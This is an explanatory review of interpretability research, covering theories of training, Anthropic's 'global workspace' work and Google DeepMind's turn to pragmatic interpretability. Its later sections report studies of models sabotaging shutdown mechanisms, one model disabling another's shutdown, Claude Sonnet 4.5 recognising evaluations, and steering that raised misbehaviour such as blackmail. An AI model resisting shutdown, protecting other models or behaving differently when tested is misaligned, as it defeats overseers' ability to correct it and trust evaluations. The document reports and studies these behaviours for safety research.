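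The best-known empirical laws are the neural scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, the error on new data falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data or the number of weights. For computation C,

L(C) = kC^(−p)

where L is the loss and researchers fit the constants k and p to measurements. If p were 0.05, using ten times as much computation would cut the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut it by 11% again. Engineers can therefore measure small models and estimate the loss of a large one before they pay for it. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict p from the data and the architecture. In this respect scaling laws resemble Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

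Theorists have a better explanation of another law, which concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction. On a simple bowl with loss ½hw², a training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and w grows without limit. When researchers train typical networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. The explanation is that overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Anyone can check the value 2/η on a network that nobody has studied before.

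Besides the rule that carries learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones, there is a rule for scaling them in proportion to batch size, the number of examples the network sees at each step. Suppose two successive batches give gradients g₁ and g₂. Two steps with learning rate η change the weights by ηg₁ + ηg₂. One step with learning rate 2η on the combined batch changes them by 2η(g₁ + g₂)/2, which is the same amount. The match is approximate because the first small step slightly alters the gradient for the second. For the adaptive optimisers common in language model training, theorists argue that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size instead.

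Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, provide an example of shared behaviour. Researchers trained models with quite different architectures and gave each of them the same random noise. The models produced nearly identical images. The data must therefore determine much of what these models learn, whatever their design. (Internal representations may converge as well, though that depends on how researchers compare them.)

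Most of these results are about error or the course of training, and few are about particular features. A sceptic could accept all of them and still doubt that they will lead to a theory of what happens inside a language model.

### Theory as physics, circuit work as biology

Simon and colleagues partly agree with that sceptic. They describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. A mathematical theory of training would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it.

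Simon and colleagues think that circuit researchers need theory to support their assumptions. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Others assume that they can locate a circuit in a small part of the model, or that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when each assumption should hold. Biologists understand organs partly through evolution, and Simon and colleagues expect training to help explain circuits in the same way.

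In return, circuit researchers give theorists problems to solve. They found, for example, that many language models contain induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Theorists have since worked out, in simplified models, how training produces these heads. They have done similar work on networks that learn modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, by representing numbers with waves.

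Some people think no such theory is possible, often because researchers have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They concede that a theory of whole language models would be very hard to develop, and in the near term they hope for "local theories" of individual pieces. The rule for learning rates shows that such a theory can be useful before anyone understands the whole. They also argue that even if AI systems work all this out first, people will need a theory they can follow to oversee those systems.

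A related worry is that explanations of a complex system must become too complex to use. Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to keep trying to explain networks, but a weaker argument for general laws. People built the architectures but not the trained weights, and biologists owe much of their progress to patient cataloguing.

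### Singular learning theory

Two research programmes look for laws about the inside of a network, which is closer to what interpretability researchers want. Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In the linear network, for example, doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. The best settings therefore form something like the floor of a valley, whereas classical statistics assumes a single best point at the bottom of a bowl.

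The theory measures how much freedom the weights have. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If changing two weights by u and v adds u² + v² to the loss, the allowed settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the contrasting case of (u + v)². A change in one weight can then cancel a change in the other, so the allowed settings form a strip whose width shrinks like √ε, and λ = ½. When the data fix all d weights of a model, λ is d/2, and every free direction lowers it.

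The central result, from Watanabe, concerns a Bayesian learner. Such a learner never settles on one setting of the weights but assigns probabilities to all of them and updates these as examples arrive. After n examples, the learner gives most probability to the region with the lowest value of

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss of the solution in that region. A solution can therefore win by being accurate or by having a low λ, which makes it simple in this theory's sense. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,192 for the simpler solution and 5,460 for the more accurate one, so the simpler one wins. With 100,000 examples, the more accurate one wins. The change comes at about 43,000 examples, and it is fairly abrupt.

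*Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, λ alone determines which one the learner favours. The data can therefore shape a network's internal structure, because they determine the loss surface, and its geometry determines which solution the learner favours. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) cites work suggesting that this geometry often reflects both a network's internal structure and its training data.

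However, engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, and gradient descent follows one path across the surface. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts where that path ends, so the theory needs tests on ordinary trained networks.

Ji and colleagues ran such a test on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights and 154 saved checkpoints from its training. They asked whether the geometry around a component's weights matches what the component does. First they used only interventions to find a circuit for choosing the right closing bracket in nested strings. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers. When they deleted the directions that track which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions made little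 difference. They then measured the geometry of every component separately.

At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated learning coefficients tended to do more damage, with a correlation of 0.64. But on brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

They also followed the components through training. They measured geometry by how steeply the loss rises after a small displacement of a component's weights, which largely determines the learning-coefficient estimate for small displacements. Changes in this steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's importance. Most of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model, though, since a component's steepness matched the typical component's importance almost as well, at 0.50.

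Counting the directions that the data constrain is closer to the theory's own idea, and the count was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in importance reasonably well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important by growing stronger along directions the data already constrained. So geometry and mechanism are related in this model, but a researcher couldn't yet use the count to tell when a bracket circuit is forming. The evidence also comes from a single model, which performs its one artificial task only moderately well.

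### Computational mechanics

The other programme, computational mechanics, studies what any good predictor has to keep track of. It treats the training data as the output of a source with hidden states. The current state affects which token comes next and which state follows. Someone who knows how the source works but sees only its tokens can't be sure of its state, so the best they can do is give each state a probability and update the probabilities after every token.

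Suppose a source has two states, A and B. State A produces the token "x" 90% of the time, and state B produces it 20% of the time. After each token, the source switches state with probability 10%. An observer who starts at 50% for each state and sees an "x" should raise the probability of A to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. The observer should then lower it to 75% before the next token, because the source may have switched.

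With three states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Every sequence of tokens leads to one such point. The set of all these points depends only on the source, so theorists can draw it before they train a network. They predict that a network that predicts the source well will contain the same shape in its activations, because the belief summarises all the information that past tokens provide about future ones.

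*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests this with a three-state source called Mess3, whose beliefs form an intricate fractal. Researchers trained a transformer on the source's output, recorded its activations for all inputs, and searched for a two-dimensional projection of them that matched the beliefs. They found one that closely resembled the predicted fractal. Supporters of general principles want this kind of result because the prediction about the network's internals is detailed and needs no list of its parts. The projection is a form of linear probe, so Olah's warning about dog heads applies, and finding it doesn't prove that the network uses the beliefs. However, an accidental match is much less likely with a fractal than with a yes-or-no label.

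*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the theory to predict intermediate activations as well as final ones. An observer updates beliefs one token at a time, whereas an attention layer combines information from all earlier tokens at once. The paper describes attention as moving information within the triangle until the full shape emerges. It also notes that recurrent networks contain the same geometry despite their different design. All of these predictions require a source whose hidden states the experimenter knows. Nobody has written down the hidden states behind English text, so researchers can't yet use the theory to predict what shape to look for in a commercial language model.

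### Anthropic's "global workspace"

Researchers can also reach a general claim by starting from a commercial model. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that a person can report and reason with information once it enters a small shared workspace that these processes can read. The Anthropic researchers claim that language models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether it involves subjective experience.

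Their tools are close to those of circuit research. They measured how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and later ones. They then averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the "France" direction to the activations makes the model more likely to produce "France" at some point, across many contexts. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at once.

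*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) tests what the J-space does by changing it. One experiment replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the ones for China. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, one edit would have changed at most one answer.

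Another test separated the J-space from the rest of the model's activity. The J-space holds 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then tried to replace its choice with another. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything outside the J-space.

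The model seems not to need the J-space for much of what it does. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish. When they deleted the most active J-space directions throughout a text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero, while multiple-choice performance hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell less if the model wrote out its steps.

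The paper's main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its title refers to language models in general. The researchers confirmed key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6, so the evidence covers four models from one company. They don't know how the workspace depends on a model's size or when in training it appears. Their method finds only concepts that match a single token, so they can't rule out that it misses part of the workspace. For now, the workspace is a detailed hypothesis about how models are organised, which other groups can test on their own models.

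### Whether general laws are too coarse to use

A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that even a true law may be useless for safety. Engineers make models safer through specific interventions, such as adjusting rewards during training or steering activations while the model runs. A single quantity for the whole model, like the temperature of a gas, is almost certainly too coarse to guarantee that the next token is harmless. The commenter thinks a variable is worth having only if people can change it easily and predictably. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model past its safeguards, someone who averages over millions of weights will miss the problem.

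The essay's author replies that the "second law" was only an illustration. Engineers can't learn how to build an engine from the real second law of thermodynamics, but they can learn not to waste time on perpetual motion. The author also says the messy details of features and circuits are useful and asks only for more attention to other approaches.

That reply is more of a concession than it needs to be, because some general laws already pass the commenter's test. An engineer who changes the learning rate η can predict that sharpness will settle near 2/η, and can use the rules for batch size and width to decide which settings to change and by how much. But these laws help people train models efficiently, and nobody can use sharpness to make a model more honest. Simon and colleagues list how curvature affects the features a network learns as an open question. So the commenter is right about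 the laws that exist today, particularly where the danger is rare failures, but not about general claims as such.

One general claim in the workspace paper did suggest an intervention. If models reason with the same representations they use for things they might say, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it reasons there. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved, although they hadn't trained that directly. Removing a list of ethical concepts from the trained model's J-space raised its score on a deception test from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. The rest came from something the list or the method didn't capture.

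The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic. The model might then carry it out without using the J-space, which it also doesn't use when it continues a passage in Spanish.

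## The turn to pragmatic interpretability in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote that its two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. In December 2025, the same team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Most other groups changed less, and some researchers had independently stopped studying circuits before then.

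### Daniel Tan's departure

Daniel Tan wrote in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, at the end of 2024, that he wanted to understand the goals and beliefs of AI systems and cared about small circuits only if they helped with that. He considered the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. He argued that if methods for finding circuits worked well, researchers would already have mapped many of them in open models with seven billion weights.

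Tan had spent six months working on circuits. He built a tool for viewing circuits made of SAE features, then worked on extending the method with transcoders in a training programme under Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team. He came away thinking that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuit behind refusals in a small open model, Gemma 2B, and found little. Tan blames some of this on poor mentorship and his own lack of interest in methods, so his results are weak evidence about the field, but his point about the missing circuits doesn't depend on them.

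Tan moved to work like that of Owain Evans, whose group had described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Anyone can test a new model for this without looking inside it. Tan thought such findings revealed something general about how language models think. So although he called his new approach "prosaic", he was moving from studying circuits to seeking something close to general principles, and he had no particular safety task in mind.

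One commenter objected that "interpretability" doesn't fit this work because it concerns only inputs and outputs. Tan agreed that he had been wrong to describe it as a study of model internals. He kept the name because the aims were similar, and hoped to combine many such results into a behavioural science of language models. He compared circuit research to curing diseases by understanding every gene, and his own approach to inoculation, which doctors practised long before germ theory. He also pointed out that companies now surround their models with tools and other software, so a circuit inside one transformer explains less of the system that people use.

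### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team had begun to doubt SAEs, its main tool. It could make them reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but it didn't know what error would be low enough or what a better score would let anyone do. The order of posts in *GDM Interp Progress Updates* indicates that the team was already hiring for applied interpretability when it published its conclusions about SAEs.

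That verdict came in March 2025 from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already help with some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful user requests, even when the message contains a jailbreak, text meant to get a model past its safeguards.

They compared two kinds of probe on the activations x of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. An ordinary linear probe gives every number in x its own weight:

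score = w·x + c

An SAE probe uses only the strengths of k chosen dictionary entries, numbered here from 1 to k:

score = v₁f₁(x) + … + vₖfₖ(x) + c

Both probes learn their weights from labelled examples. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe that uses only those concepts is less likely to learn patterns that hold only in the training data.

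The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned some harmful text into innocuous requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. The ordinary test used another 1,014 prompts of the same kind. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data and new innocuous requests, such as repeating a text in capitals.

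Smith and colleagues measured each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

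In another comparison, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x. It scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Since this probe could use the whole reconstruction, the limit on the number of features can't explain the drop. The SAE must have discarded some information that helps a probe generalise.

However, the SAEs were useful before the comparison began. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences from the data. That also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed. The linear probe scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by much. Smith and colleagues would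 have considered a near tie encouraging, but the SAEs did not come that close.

The researchers were unsure why the SAEs failed. Perhaps harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few concepts, or perhaps it is, but the SAEs had learned those concepts badly. The researchers also became less confident that even a perfect SAE should perform best, since accidental patterns in the data can have clean features too.

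Smith and colleagues considered their result too weak to justify changing course alone, but other groups had similar ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that simple baselines could match them, even at finding flaws in data. The team's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called the results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months before. Two of the paper's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the studies are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on using SAEs to steer models and to make them forget information, as well as work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs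 in detecting biological misuse when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

Google DeepMind's team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating mysterious failures, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was mostly improving reconstruction scores. By his account, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. The question-mark feature and the harmful-intent probes fit that description.

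### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's next well-known result was about models resisting shutdown, and it didn't involve activations. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* had described an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 was told, partway through a series of maths problems, that it would be shut down before it finished. In 79 of 100 runs, it sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, meant to find out why models do this.

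Gemini had to request problems one at a time until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. When it made its third request, it received a problem and a warning that the next request would shut it down. If it obeyed, it could never submit its answers. The team counted an episode as compliant only if Gemini immediately made that next request, and ran 1,000 episodes for each version of the experiment:

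| Version | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers developed the third version from the second by reading the reasoning that Gemini writes before it acts. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that it was unclear which instruction mattered more, so the researchers added wording to specify this. The same wording removed all attempts to avoid shutdown in o3 and o4-mini over 500 episodes.

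The 7% figure makes the behavior look worse than it was, because the team's strict definition counted a model as failing if it read a file before obeying or tried to submit its answers early. The clarified instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes did nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the improvement therefore came from explaining how to comply. The 100% figure does not rule out occasional failures, since a run of 1,000 episodes without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

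The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. It did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, which this experiment was too noisy to measure. In many of the failed episodes, Gemini's reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

A commenter on the post thought the team had missed the interesting part, which was that a model has a reason to resist shutdown once it infers that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and that this applies to almost any task. On this view, clear instructions outweighed the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. Someone defending the study replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and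 that the first is enough to explain the results. Both accounts fit the percentages in the table. To distinguish between the two accounts, researchers would need situations in which no instruction mentions shutdown and no assigned task depends on avoiding it.

In later experiments, the clarified wording did not always stop models from resisting shutdown. Palisade's own stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording when DeepMind tested them in its own environment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, confirms that wording matters a great deal. It also found that models were less likely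 to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important instructions.

Experiments in 2026 produced a case that the explanation doesn't cover. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. The 2025 study explains behavior in one environment but doesn't provide a rule that predicts what models will do in others.

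### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

The second case that influenced Google DeepMind's team was Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, outlined earlier. Before the model's release in autumn 2025, researchers gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody was logging its actions. It misbehaved in none, but in over 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Apollo Research also tested the model and couldn't rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

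Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the details of the steering. One pair of contrasting prompts was "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user". The difference between the activations at the end of each gave the direction:

v = a(testing) − a(conversation)

The researchers subtracted it from the model's activations h at every token, with a strength α that they chose by hand:

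h′ = h − αv

They tried four directions from pairs of prompts and ten SAE features with labels such as "fictional content and entities". All fourteen made the model mention tests less often. Some also caused it to begin misbehaving, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most directions produced rates between 0% and 5%. Ten random SAE features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply caused by disturbing the model.

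Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests and partly because it had genuinely improved, though short accounts usually give only the first reason. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering, more often than Sonnet 4.5 did with steering. In another set of 50 scenarios, about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time, and steering raised its misbehaviour only from zero to one or a few cases, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a set about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour stayed at zero under steering.

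Even the 8–9% needs some caution, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effect without making the output incoherent. They acknowledge that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning in some cases. A direction for "testing" may also include something about ethical behaviour, though the prompts don't mention ethics.

Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs, despite years of work on them, had failed to beat a direction from one pair of prompts. The system card doesn't allow a fair comparison, because the researchers scaled the two kinds of direction differently. In longer conversations, where another AI system tried to lead Sonnet 4.5 astray, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts. The other was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content, which the researchers had noticed because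 its activity on these tests had grown during training. So SAEs again helped people find something they weren't looking for, which fits Nanda's account of them.

### The working rules of December 2025

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned these experiences into a way of choosing and running projects. The team gave two main reasons for the change. First, the results of ambitious work had been disappointing. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of going away, and causal experiments were hard to interpret because models can repair themselves after an intervention. Second, models had begun to scheme and to recognise tests, so researchers could study behaviour that had previously been hypothetical.

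The team recommends starting a project with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well. The researchers then choose a proxy task to stand in for that goal. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in powerful systems, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and another can try to discover it. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about their progress. The team admits that people can optimise a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now" might score perfectly but miss strategic deception.

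The next rule is to try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning and training a linear probe, and to develop something more complicated only after these fail. The team no longer believes that methods that use a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than those that don't. This is the main lesson it took from the shutdown study, where it stopped as soon as the simple method worked.

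These rules let researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, which can be extended once, after which researchers should find an objective task that confirms their insight or move on. The confirmation shouldn't rely on interpretability's own concepts, so "this direction increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature appears to represent test awareness". Exploration should also begin in a setting that resembles future systems. The team holds projects on toy models or GPT-2 to a higher standard because their findings may be quirks of those models.

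One of its examples concerns reasoning models, which are base models trained further to work through problems step by step. Two researchers compared such a model with its base model token by token. The models mostly agreed, except at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. Given the word "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack, but not at the right times. To check, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers started without a task and found one at the end, and their result is a claim about what a type of training adds, not a list of circuits.

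The work on Sonnet 4.5 followed these rules only loosely. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did it, told Google DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards believing that it was in real use, and then noticed that the model blackmailed people more often. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team needs a time limit less because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. This is plausible, but then Google DeepMind's best example supports its preference for simple methods more than its rule about choosing a task first.

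The team also thinks most facts about today's models won't matter directly for safety, because future models will be different. It expects the methods to carry over instead, but this also needs testing on more than one model.

### What other groups did

Of the larger groups, only Google DeepMind's team announced a change of aim. It described ambitious work as one bet among several and didn't call for it to stop. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said more bluntly that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

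Anthropic added applied work while it continued reverse-engineering models. In March 2025, the month of Google DeepMind's decision on SAEs, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the attribution graphs described earlier and applied them to an 18-layer language model. That July, according to the post list in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, it published a note on AI agents that audit models for misalignment, partly with interpretability tools. The Sonnet 4.5 tests came about two months later. Anthropic's applied work built on the ambitious work, since ten of the fourteen directions in those tests came from an SAE.

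At OpenAI, Gao's team kept the ambitious aim and published its weight-sparse transformers in late 2025. Apollo Research is harder to place. Two of its researchers led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a January survey written with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Smith and colleagues later referred readers to it for a list of the flaws in SAEs. Apollo also compared probes for deception and ran behavioural tests on Sonnet 4.5. It did this applied work alongside research on mechanisms, which does not amount to a change of aim. Bilal Chughtai, one of the survey's two lead authors, did later co-write Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision.

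Researchers at Goodfire, a startup that Tan had expected to turn interpretability into products, helped spread circuit tracing. They presented a video course on attribution graphs with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia, a website where people can examine the features and circuits of open models, announced the course and a joint research post in *The Residual Stream*. For one part of the post, four teams built and compared eleven types of transcoder. Google DeepMind had made SAEs a lower priority, but its researchers evidently still worked on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs.

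Pragmatic interpretability was less of a change for universities. Potts, who works at Stanford, points out that academics have drawn practical improvements from interpretability since at least 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new analysis method to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Most of his examples concern performance, though, whereas Google DeepMind wants to solve safety problems.

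*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worked on pragmatic interpretability that year. Wiblin estimates that mechanistic interpretability as a whole has hundreds of researchers. If both figures are about right, the pragmatists are a minority. But the review's list of people associated with the approach includes Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the category's boundaries are loose.

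### Where things stood in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, the ambitious and pragmatic programmes were both still active and often used the same tools. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether steering with that feature will change the model's behaviour. This finding about circuits is useful to anyone who steers models, whether or not they are interested in circuits.

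The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" and described an attempt to make them easier to use. An ordinary SAE lists active features separately for each token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of features, many concerned only with syntax. The researchers instead averaged the activations over a whole conversational turn and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

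An AI judge preferred the new features as a full description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. The new features were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the ordinary features, which often include specific words. Losing those words may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know whether a model is misbehaving, but it does matter to someone who wants a complete inventory.

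The inventories were also growing. In June 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) released a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models, and it had already added weight-sparse transformers to its circuit-tracing tools. Looking up a head does not explain it, but researchers can now compare far more models than they could when Tan complained about the lack of circuits.

The problem that had made the Sonnet 4.5 case famous had also grown. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, the model remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Its internal representations also seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

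## The arguments for and against the pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind doesn't present its case for pragmatic interpretability as a formal argument, but most of the case rests on five premises:

1. Powerful and possibly dangerous AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Near-complete understanding of large models is still far off.
3. Partial understanding already helps with safety problems.
4. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress if they don't test it on objective tasks.
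5. Curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies.

The team concludes that most interpretability researchers who want AI to go well should pick a safety problem and a proxy task. It now thinks its strongest argument is that the new approach seems to work, so its case might hold even if one of its premises is wrong.

Our distance from near-complete understanding counts only against enumeration, because the kind of theory Simon and colleagues want is meant to leave out most details. The usefulness of partial understanding also counts mainly against enumeration, or at least against the demand that it be complete. Short timelines count against both strategies, and perhaps more against the search for general principles, since Simon and colleagues remind impatient readers that major sciences usually took decades to develop. The over-supply of curiosity-driven work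 and the danger of self-deception also count against both, though self-deception is a greater problem for people who judge a catalogue by its reconstruction error than for theorists who commit to numerical predictions.

### Short timelines

Google DeepMind's team wants its research to produce useful results within about ten years. It especially values results within two to five, because it thinks human-level AI could arrive that soon. But short timelines can also be a reason to speed up interpretability research. Amodei wants more effort on interpretability because he sees a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could come to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

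Suppose a long project has a probability q of finishing too late to be worth anything. To match a quick project, it has to be worth 1/(1 − q) times as much if it finishes in time, or 2.5 times as much if q is 60%. Someone who believes in a general theory of deep learning might easily think such a theory is worth more than that, so short timelines don't show that the quick project is better without some estimate of what each project would achieve.

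The team has another reason for wanting quick results, which it thinks applies even if human-level AI is twenty years away. It believes that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with feedback moves faster for the same effort. This argument depends heavily on the premise about self-deception.

Timelines also affect which systems researchers should prepare for. The team expects dangerous AI to look roughly like today's language models if it arrives soon. It concedes that people who expect something very different might reasonably prefer foundational science, but doubts that anyone can tell which findings would carry over. It suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

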